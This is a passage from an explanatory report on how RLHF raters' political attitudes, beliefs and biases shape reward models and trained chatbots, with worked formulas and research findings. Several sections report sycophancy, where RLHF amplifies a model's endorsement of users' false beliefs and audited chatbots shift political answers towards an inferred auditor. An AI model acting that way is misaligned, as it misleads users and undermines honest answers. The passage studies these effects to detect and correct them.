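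The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. In each of three pairs, the prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other.

To compare raters across the whole dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

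inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one type of harm / average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for one type of harm vary as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than raters above it. In their abstract, the researchers describe this gap between the groups as a shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

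They also report that filtering changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they describe a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

Careful judgement may also look like inconsistency when measured by this ratio. Suppose one prompt is a worried parent's question about self-harm and another is a request for self-harm instructions. A rater who objects to the whole subject might give both a harm score of 90, while another gives the question 10 and the request 90. The second rater is making a sensible distinction, but their scores vary more within this type of harm. Filtering by this ratio could therefore favour raters with strict attitudes to certain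 subjects, which would raise harm scores without making them more reliable.

Inconsistency is different from bias. An opponent of gun control who marks down every answer that recommends licences would pass a consistency test that repeated the same items, while a rater with no opinion about guns might fail it without favouring either side. In PluriHarms, political leaning did not significantly predict the inconsistency ratio, and neither did age, education or income. Removing inconsistent raters may reduce noise, but it won't remove consistent partisans, who may then make up a larger share of the pool.

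### What raters think the system can do

Raters may also disagree because they have different beliefs about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it sometimes swerves. Two raters who both want a quick and safe journey could therefore choose different roads.

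The researchers tested this with videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned people to watch an introductory video of the car driving well, one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The analysis covered 46 people from each group and used only the choices they felt extremely confident about.

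People who had seen a video of a crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen a video of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the usual standard. If we ignore ties, a random person from the crash group would have a stronger preference for cautious driving than a random person from the good-driving group about two thirds of the time. People who saw no video did not differ significantly from either group.

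Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the correlations in the toxicity study. However, a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, not just about this car. The researchers also analysed data from only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because of strict attention checks.

A similar belief could affect ratings of political answers. A rater might choose a bland answer about abortion because they doubt that a chatbot can handle the subject well, even though they would welcome a franker answer from a doctor. Their choice would reflect their attitude to AI, but in the preference data it would look like a preference for neutrality.

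### Tastes that run in opposite directions

Averaging raters' judgements is less of a problem when raters value the same things to different degrees. If everyone prefers accurate answers but some care about accuracy more than others, a more accurate answer is still an improvement for all of them. If some people want what others dislike, the average can favour answers that part of the group considers worse.

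Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, looked for both patterns in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The raters judged things such as faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, but not AI answers. For faces, people differed mainly in how much weight they gave to shared preferences. For artworks, most people preferred figurative to abstract art, but 28% were on the opposite side of the main dimension of taste.

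People's preferences varied continuously, with many near the middle and a tail extending past zero, so these 28% were not a separate group. The size of the tail also depended on who was rating. By a stricter measure, 9.6% of the original raters had tastes opposed to the majority's overall, compared with 3.1% of 129 students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks.

The distance formula for pairwise choices implies that a lean towards gun control makes an answer more attractive to supporters of gun control and less attractive to opponents. Political preferences would therefore be more like preferences for art, which vary more from person to person, than preferences for faces.

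Raters may disagree a little even about length, which they reward on average. Chen and colleagues estimated an average weight of 0.23 for length in PRISM, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal.

Higashi also found that age, sex and other background information explained little about individual tastes in the datasets where he could check. A pool of art raters balanced by age and sex could therefore still lean heavily towards figurative art. Political views may be different, since they often vary with background, but a demographically balanced pool of raters does not guarantee balanced attitudes.

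### Telling the explanations apart

In the gun-control example, the opponent gave the chatbot's answer a 3 for helpfulness because of biased assimilation. In real preference data, the same score could come from a rater who lives far from the nearest police station and thinks the answer ignores people like them, or from one who wanted practical advice and got a policy summary. It could also come from a rater who fully understands the answer and accepts its evidence, but still believes the state has no right to require licences.

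Sap and colleagues went furthest in separating raters' attitudes from their backgrounds, because they measured both in the same people. But some beliefs correlated very strongly with demographic characteristics. Background can also influence ratings by shaping beliefs, and these correlations can't show how much of its effect works that way.

Differences in how raters interpret the instructions are harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the difference. PRISM's questions about the reasons for each choice give some evidence, but raters may also understand words such as "factual" differently.

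The hardest distinction to draw is between a biased judgement and a real difference in values. A strong supporter of free speech who gives a prejudiced post a low rating for offensiveness may have missed the prejudice, or may have seen it and been less offended. The toxicity study asked for people's own impressions, so a low rating was not a mistake under its instructions. To know whether raters had misread the post, the researchers would have had to ask them separately what it said about Black people.

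## How rater attitudes pass into the reward model and the trained system

A reward model learns only which answer a rater chose, not why. Its training depends on how often the raters as a group chose each answer.

### Many raters, one score

Suppose many raters compare answers A and B, and each has their own probability of picking A. Training minimises the total penalty with a single predicted probability, P, for all of them. If p̄ is the average of the raters' probabilities, the expected penalty per choice is

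−p̄ × ln P − (1 − p̄) × ln(1 − P)

This is smallest when P equals p̄. Reversing the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the difference between the two scores:

gap = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

Take the two equally good answers on gun control again, with A at +1 and B at −1. Under the distance-based preference formula, raters at +1 pick A 73% of the time and raters at −1 pick it 27% of the time. If 70% of the pool stands at +1 and 30% at −1, then

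p̄ = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 ≈ 0.592

gap = ln(0.592 / 0.408) ≈ 0.37

A leads by 0.37 points only because of who was in the pool. B would have to be about 0.45 points better in quality to tie.

Collecting more labels from this pool would shrink the random error towards zero but would not remove the nine-point gap between 59% and an even split. The share choosing A typically differs from 59% by about five percentage points with 100 independent labels, and by about half a point with 10,000.

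A balanced pool has a milder problem, which is that it makes real differences in quality look smaller. If half the raters are at +1 and half at −1, their leans cancel when two answers are equally good, and the answers get equal scores. But if A is one point better, raters at +1 pick it 88% of the time and raters at −1 pick it 50% of the time. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 points instead of 1.

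### Raters who work under the same conditions

Raters can also share a bias for reasons other than politics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers.

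The paper still gives a useful account of how rater effects add up. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the chance of picking an answer by δ in those labels, the average chance across all labels changes by f × δ. In one of its examples, strain affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of picking one answer, so an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The score gap between the two answers is then about 0.12.

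This shift survives even if the raters never influence each other, because all the changes go in the same direction. Correlation between raters causes a different problem, which is that their labels contain less information than their number suggests. If N raters work in equal groups of n, and judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

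If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The share choosing an answer would then typically be off by about seven percentage points, instead of 1.6 with 1,000 independent raters, so a developer could easily overlook a three-point lean.

The same arithmetic applies to attitudes. Suppose a developer hires 1,000 people through five local offices, and people in each office tend to share a view on guns. Even if such offices have no lean on average, these five may lean one way, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn that lean. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, nobody has directly measured this correlation among the raters who produce preference data.

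### From a small lead to a one-sided system

Training the policy can turn a small score gap into a large difference in behaviour. The policy maximises its average reward minus β times its distance from the starting model. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

score − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

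Setting A's value equal to B's and rearranging gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and β is 0.1, the trained policy's odds of writing A are exp(0.374 / 0.1), or about 42 to 1. The policy therefore writes A 98% of the time, although the raters chose it only 59% of the time. The table shows how often the policy writes A for other values of β, and for a starting model that is more likely to write B.

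| Penalty strength β | Starting model writes A half the time | Starting model writes A one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 91% |

The policy matches the raters' 59% in only one cell. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this match requires β to be 1 and the starting model to give all answers equal probability, which no real language model does. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a minority view among raters almost disappears from the system's answers. This can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. When they sampled pairs of answers from the language model Llama-2-7B, it often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that this is partly due to differences in length, since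 longer texts have lower probabilities.

Matching the split among raters isn't always desirable. If 59% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the others make careless mistakes, a developer would want the system to give the correct answer nearly every time. Amplifying the majority's preference helps when that preference reflects the quality of the answers, but does harm when it reflects the make-up of the rater pool. The score gap is the same in both cases.

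The example leaves out a lot, most importantly that a policy can write more than two answers. Suppose a third answer, C, is as good as the others but covers both sides, so it sits at 0. Our 70–30 pool would pick C over A 51% of the time and over B 61% of the time. If the data include all three comparisons, the policy starts out equally likely to write each answer, and β is 0.1, the trained policy would write C about 61% of the time, A 38% and B 1%. So a lopsided pool can still produce a mostly balanced system, provided the raters compared some balanced answers.

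The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, but developers often stop before then. Training a reward model on one pair also changes its scores for others, so a lean on gun control might spread to questions about hunting or be weakened by thousands of unrelated comparisons.

### What a score means when raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

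With unlimited data covering every pair of answers equally, the fitted scores provably rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers, with all kinds of raters pooled. An answer with a high score therefore usually wins its comparisons, but it may not be the one that does people the most good.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Say that 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points (these numbers are invented). Mentioning it brings an average benefit of

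0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

The answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Graded judgements could record how much the grant matters to the minority, but they would bring back the differences in how people use a scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

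Hidden differences between raters do not always change the ranking. If they add the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the scores still put the answers in order of average benefit. Thurstone assumed something similar about handwriting. Political attitudes violate this assumption because they raise the value of one answer and lower the value of its rival for the same person. No method that uses only anonymous choices can always recover the average benefit.

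Voting rules also give raters who want to influence the finished system a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the 30% of raters at −1 realise that they are outnumbered and pick B every time instead of 73% of the time. A's share then falls from 59% to 51%, which nearly eliminates its lead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then used them to score pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. The combined model was not given the criterion each rater had used, and its scores were a compromise between helpfulness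 and harmlessness.

### How training amplifies agreement

If a pool of raters leans to one side of an issue such as gun control, its judgements favour that side whoever is asking. A preference for agreeing with the user, of the kind Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, instead favours whichever side the user takes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training strengthens this tendency to agree with the user.

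They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let E be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be exp(score / β), the weight that training gives to an answer. In the notation used here, their result is

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(E, w) / average w

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when endorsing answers tend to have larger weights. If the starting model endorses false beliefs at a rate of s, the covariance is

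s × (1 − s) × (average w of endorsing answers − average w of the others)

For example, suppose the model endorses a belief 20% of the time, and the average weight is 2 for answers that endorse it and 1 for the rest. The covariance is 0.16 and the overall average weight is 1.2, so endorsement rises by 0.16/1.2, or about 13 percentage points, to 33%. With the same weights, if the model had almost never endorsed the belief, the covariance would be close to zero and endorsement would barely rise.

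Under weak training (a large β), endorsement rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong training (a small β) depends more on the few highest scores. For example, if every correction scores 0, while 99% of endorsing answers score −0.1 and the other 1% score 1, the average favours correction. With β at 1, endorsement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%, but with β at 0.1 it rises to 98%, because the rare high-scoring answers get enormous weights. A developer who checks only average scores would not expect this increase.

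Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. For every pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, they take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer, then average these across all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, endorsing answers have the higher average score exactly when this average is positive. It can be negative even if raters usually prefer the endorsing answer. If they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average is about −0.11, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preferences in the other nine.

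To see how often public reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

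The sign of the gap also predicted how sycophancy would change under stronger selection. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's scores affect behaviour. The claim that raters' beliefs affect those scores is supported only by the mathematics, because the experiment started with finished reward models and nobody knew what their raters believed.

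Raters may reward agreement out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena votes on moral questions fit this conjecture, but a proper test would randomly assign people to judge answers to their own prompts or to someone else's.

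### Whose opinions reward models favour

Another approach is to put survey questions to a reward model and see whose answers it scores highest. Elle (2025) did this with seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. One test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with results for 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income and party. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and measured how close they came to each group's answers.

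How close the match was depended most on the model. In a second test using PRISM, agreement with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups from best matched to worst was mostly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 in the survey data. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with more extreme political views were among the groups they matched worst.

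The conversion to percentages may explain part of this. If a model gives three options scores of 1, 0 and 0, the percentages are about 58, 21 and 21. If its scores are ten times larger, the first option gets nearly 100%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that each reward model has its own scale, so the same gap in scores doesn't mean the same thing in two models. A model with small gaps would produce nearly even percentages, like those of a group whose members disagree. Committed partisans tend to agree among themselves, so they would look like a poor match for it whichever side it favoured.

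Comparing two opposing statements avoids this problem, because it matters only which one scores higher. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This lean was strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. These results describe older models, and the statements a language model writes as typically conservative may not be ones that conservatives would choose.

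An overall bias score can come out near zero when a reward model leans in opposite directions on different topics. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models. The five strong reward models they examined closely tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and professions. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, higher scores went with more avoidance of racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) but less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model with a good benchmark score has no lean.

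An audit's results also depend on how its prompts are worded. One of the five reward models picked the more pleasant of two situations only 42% of the time when the prompt was a general question, but 69% when it asked for a pleasant situation. The lower figure mostly reflects an unclear question rather than bad judgement.

Audits of finished chatbots are also hard to interpret because the system may adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six language models all leaned left by default but moved to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved most, although they also had the most room to move. A left-leaning answer in an audit may therefore come from a lean in the preference data, adaptation to the auditor's apparent politics,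 or both.

### The model underneath

None of these audits recorded the attitudes of the people who supplied the preference data, so they can't show that the raters caused the leans. Developers normally build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which already reflects opinions in its training text, so the leans could have been there before any rater made a choice.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Even when the same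 developer trained both kinds of model on the same preference data, a Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first and a Gemma-based one ranked "Love" first. The underlying language models already differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stabilised about a third of the way through without disappearing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.

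This is strong evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's values, because only the underlying model changed. But preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is very different from preferring one gun policy to another, and one-word answers are unlike anything raters normally judge. The gap also narrowed as the preference data grew, so the raters' choices clearly had an effect too.

Fulay and colleagues found further evidence that raters alone don't explain the political lean of reward models. They also trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, without human preference data. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with openly documented training data, and used four collections of facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning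 ones. The lean may have come from pretraining, or the collections may have contained a subtler connection between truth and politics. The researchers ruled out simple differences in wording as the main explanation for three of the four collections, but left the cause open.

Pretraining also affects the finished system through the policy, which starts from a pretrained model too. That model's starting odds remain in the formula however carefully the developer chooses the raters. In the earlier table, with β at 1, a starting model that was more likely to produce B cut A's share from 59% to 27%.

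To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the raters and the underlying model in the same experiment. Two pools with opposite, measured attitudes would judge the same pairs of answers, and the researcher would train a reward model on each pool's choices from each of two pretrained models. Suppose the pools are 70–30 in opposite directions, which moves the score gap by 0.37 either way, and that the pretrained models move it by 0.2 either way. On new pairs of equally good answers, A's lead over B might then look like this:

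| Underlying model | 70% of raters at +1 | 30% of raters at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Second model | 0.17 | −0.57 |

Changing the raters moves the lead by 0.74 points, and changing the underlying model moves it by 0.40. The two columns would be identical if the raters had no effect, and the two rows would be identical if pretraining had none. The test pairs would have to be absent from the training data, because a reward model with enough labels on a pair can fit the raters' choices whatever model it started from. Christian and colleagues varied the underlying model and the preference data but did not select raters by attitude. Their results therefore show that the rows differ, but not how much the columns differ.

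## How rater effects can be detected and corrected

### When an attitude counts as an error

Before developers can correct for raters' attitudes, they have to decide what the raters' role is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions.

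Suppose an opponent of gun control gives an answer recommending licences a 3 for helpfulness. If his job is to extend the designers' judgement and they would have given it a 5, his 3 is an error even if he thought about it carefully. If he is supplying evidence about whether the answer is accurate, his score is wrong only to the extent that his politics moved it away from what the facts justify. If he is supplying evidence about public opinion, his attitude is part of what the developer wants to measure, and the error to look for is having too many or too few people like him in the pool. If he has authority, the developer has no right to correct his score.

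The raters' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Ouyang and colleagues said they were training InstructGPT on their own preferences as researchers. According to Coyne, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing labellers, which fits that aim. The same cut-off would not work for a developer who wants to know what the public thinks, because it removes people for disagreeing with the designers. High agreement between raters is a good sign on a factual question, but a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

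Coyne recommends collecting judgements separately for different qualities, with designers deciding on tone, well-informed raters assessing facts, and a representative panel settling political controversies. The last of these is harder to accept than the others, because the public could vote for a chatbot to stay silent about a settled fact. One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. Coyne grants that this question has a factual answer but would still give the decision to the public.

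Misreading an answer is an error in all of these roles. A rater who places an answer at 7 when it belongs at 6 is judging a proposal that the answer doesn't make. Developers can therefore correct assimilation and contrast without deciding whose values should count, but correcting a rater's dislike of gun licences would require that decision.

### Making a lean visible

Preference datasets often lack the information needed to detect political bias among raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater IDs are not reliably available in the data that outsiders can analyse. Without them, nobody can tell whether the same people keep choosing the same political side. Datasets also need to link each ID to the rater's own position on the issue, because party affiliation and background are poor substitutes.

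Asking raters for that position just before the task may influence their ratings. Someone who has just declared strong opposition to gun control may feel obliged to judge accordingly. For this reason, the control group in *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of ambiguous hate speech, answers questions about identity only after labelling the posts. But asking afterwards lets the ratings influence the answers, as may have happened in Sap and colleagues' study. A sensible compromise is to ask roughly a week before the task, as Beck and colleagues did with attitudes to AI, and to mix the question with others on unrelated topics.

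Developers can then use mirrored pairs, in which only the political direction changes. In one version, a well-sourced answer recommends gun licences and a poorly sourced one recommends stricter enforcement. In the other, the well-sourced answer recommends enforcement and the poorly sourced one recommends licences. If q is the advantage of better sourcing and b is the rater's lean towards gun control, the log-odds of choosing the well-sourced answer are

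q + b when it recommends licences

q − b when it recommends enforcement

Half the sum of the two log-odds is q, and half the difference is b, the rater's lean. For example, a rater who chooses the well-sourced answer 88% of the time when it recommends licences and 50% of the time when it recommends enforcement has log-odds of 2 and 0, so q and b are both 1. A rater with no lean would choose it equally often in both versions. A single judgement doesn't give a probability, so this method needs many pairs or many raters with similar views.

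Lord, Ross and Lepper could swap results between research methods in this way because they had invented the studies. With real evidence, reversing a claim may make it false, and a rater would then be right to mark it down. Mirrored pairs therefore work best with invented evidence or questions of value.

Showing raters the same item twice helps to separate firm preferences from noise. If 73 of 100 raters pick answer A only because each has a 73% chance of doing so, about 61% of the raters will make the same choice the second time. If the split instead comes from two groups with firm preferences, nearly all of them will. Raters may remember their first choice, so the repeat should come well after the original.

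A developer should also ask raters what position an answer takes separately from how good it is, to tell whether they misread the answer or have a low opinion of it. When the same person gives both ratings, one may influence the other, so it would be safer to have some raters judge position and others with similar views judge quality.

### A regression with a distance term

With these records, a developer can estimate how strongly scores depend on the distance between the rater and the answer:

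score = quality of the answer + leniency of the rater − γ × distance + noise

Distance is the gap between the rater's own position and the answer's position, and γ is the coefficient to estimate. Suppose two answers are equally good, one at 6 on the gun-control scale and the other at 2, and two equally lenient raters score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Answer at 6 | Answer at 2 |
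|---|---|---|
| Supporter, own position 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Opponent, own position 1 | 3 | 6 |

The supporter is one step from the answer at 6 and three steps from the answer at 2, and her score drops by 1.5 points over those two extra steps. The opponent's score drops by 3 points over four steps. In both cases, γ is 0.75, meaning the rater takes off three quarters of a point for each step between the answer and their own view. Every rater has to judge answers on both sides because, if these two had scored only the answer at 6, the opponent's 3 might have meant that he was a harsh marker in general.

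For pairwise judgements, the distance formula used earlier in the report gives

d = difference in general appeal + 2λ × o × (p_A − p_B)

General appeal is the same for all raters, so λ can be estimated from how choices change with the rater's position o. If raters at +1 pick A 73% of the time and raters at −1 pick it 27% of the time, the log-odds differ by 2. The two answers are two units apart, as are the two groups of raters, so the last term differs by 8λ between the groups. Setting 8λ equal to 2 gives λ = 0.25, the value assumed in the running example.

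A separate mixed panel should judge the answer's position. If the developer used each rater's own placement, some raters might place an answer far away because they disliked it, and distance would then look like the cause of the dislike. Even a well-measured γ doesn't explain why the scores are lower. Raters may be discounting claims they have grounds to doubt, or they may have different values.

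### Severity and lean

People who score school essays have long had to deal with harsh and lenient markers. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For each step on a rating scale, such as from 4 to 5, it uses

ln(probability of 5 / probability of 4) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the difficulty of the step from 4 to 5. Suppose an average rater (α = 0) is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. A more severe rater (α = 1), choosing between the same two scores, gives it a 5 only 27% of the time. Fitting the model to all raters' scores at once gives an estimate of each answer's quality that adjusts for the severity of the raters who scored it.

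The method requires different raters to score some of the same answers. If one group scores only answers that nobody else scores, low marks could mean either harsh raters or bad answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend three to five raters per item, with links between the groups. They applied the model to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries written by 19 systems and by people. Three raters were consistently lenient, three tended to be severe, and one of the severe ones also kept to the middle of the scale. Correcting for rater effects changed the ranking of the systems more than a similar model without rater terms did. The choice of raters can therefore affect which system seems best, but the study doesn't establish that the corrected ranking is right, since nobody knows the true quality of the summaries.

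The method has also worked on a much larger scale in hate-speech research. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reports a reliability of 94% for its estimates of each annotator's severity. Confusingly, a severe annotator in this research flags less, because they have a high threshold for calling something hateful.

A rater's severity is an average over everything they judge, so it can miss a bias towards one side of an issue. If a rater marks every answer in favour of gun control down by a point and every answer against it up by a point, their severity will be near zero when the batch is balanced. The Rasch model's severity correction would then leave their ratings almost unchanged. The correction also doesn't help with pairwise judgements, because a rater's severity applies equally to both answers and cancels out.

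In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied 4,276 annotators who had rated both comments about Black people and comments about white people. They estimated each annotator's severity separately for the two kinds of comment and took the difference. After allowing for how hateful the comments were, the typical Black annotator's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. The difference in severity also differed clearly between liberals and conservatives.

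This comes close to a test with mirrored pairs, but the two sets contained different comments, and insults to a group with a history of persecution may mean something different. The researchers avoid the word "bias" because they think there is no agreed true rating to measure bias against. They also tried adding a term for each annotator's response to each target group. For most annotators, this term was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the groups differed. A developer with only a few ratings per person can probably detect a lean more reliably in a group of annotators than in an individual.

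### Balanced panels favour the middle

The simplest correction is to recruit equal numbers of raters from each side of the issue. Asking raters to consider the opposite might reduce each rater's lean, but a balanced panel can work even if this fails, because opposite leans cancel out.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) gives some evidence that a panel's politics affect what a model learns. People labelled responses to news about LGBTQ+ topics, and Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so training may have reduced the political differences, but they were still visible. The study compared panels from different political groups, so it doesn't show how well a balanced panel performs.

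A balanced panel can still favour one of two equally good answers. Suppose half the raters are at +1 and half at −1, λ is 0.25, and they compare equally good answers at 0 and +1. For a rater at +1, d is −0.25, so the answer at 0 wins 44% of the time. For a rater at −1, d is 0.75, and it wins 68% of the time. The average is 56%, because raters at −1 prefer the answer at 0 more strongly than raters at +1 prefer the answer that matches their view.

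Training can turn this small advantage into a large one. A win rate of 0.56 gives the middle answer a lead of about 0.24 points. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, it ends up writing the middle answer 91% of the time.

A panel balanced between two opposing views can favour answers in the middle. Many developers would be happy with that on the morality of the death penalty, but it can do harm on questions of fact. A panel balanced between people who believe that vaccines cause autism and people who don't would favour an answer calling the question open. The middle also depends on who the two sides are, and a panel from another country might put it somewhere else.

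### Modelling each rater

A developer who can't recruit a balanced panel can use the fitted distance formula to predict what a different panel would have chosen. Suppose the actual pool is 70% at +1 and 30% at −1. If the developer sets every rater's position to 0 in the formula, the equally good answers at +1 and −1 tie, as they should. An answer at 0 still beats the one at +1 in 56% of comparisons, because a rater in the middle also prefers nearby answers.

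The developer could instead remove distance and keep only quality. The three answers would then tie, but an equally well-written answer at +3 that demands the seizure of all private guns would tie with them. The developer cannot use a statistical test to choose between these corrections, because the choice depends on whether the raters' dislike of distant positions counts as an error. Coyne's three roles are meant to settle that question.

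Coyne discusses jury learning, a method Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. It models every annotator in a dataset and has the developer specify which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva et al. (2022) describe feeding an annotator's estimated severity into a model so that it can predict labels from that annotator's perspective. But information about raters may not improve predictions much, as Chen and colleagues found with PRISM.

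Researchers can also use the same tools to reproduce a rater's leaning deliberately. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) presents a way to adjust a language model's political labels to match a particular annotator's ideology. This is useful for studying disagreement, but a chatbot that did the same for each user would closely resemble a sycophantic one.

The most serious weakness arises when developers infer raters' positions from their choices instead of asking them. This method can only detect differences between raters, so if everyone in the pool leans the same way, the lean goes undetected and becomes part of the estimated quality of the answers.

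### Scores that need support from both sides

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with opposed raters by rewarding agreement across viewpoints. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

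Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The viewpoints f_u and f_n come from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

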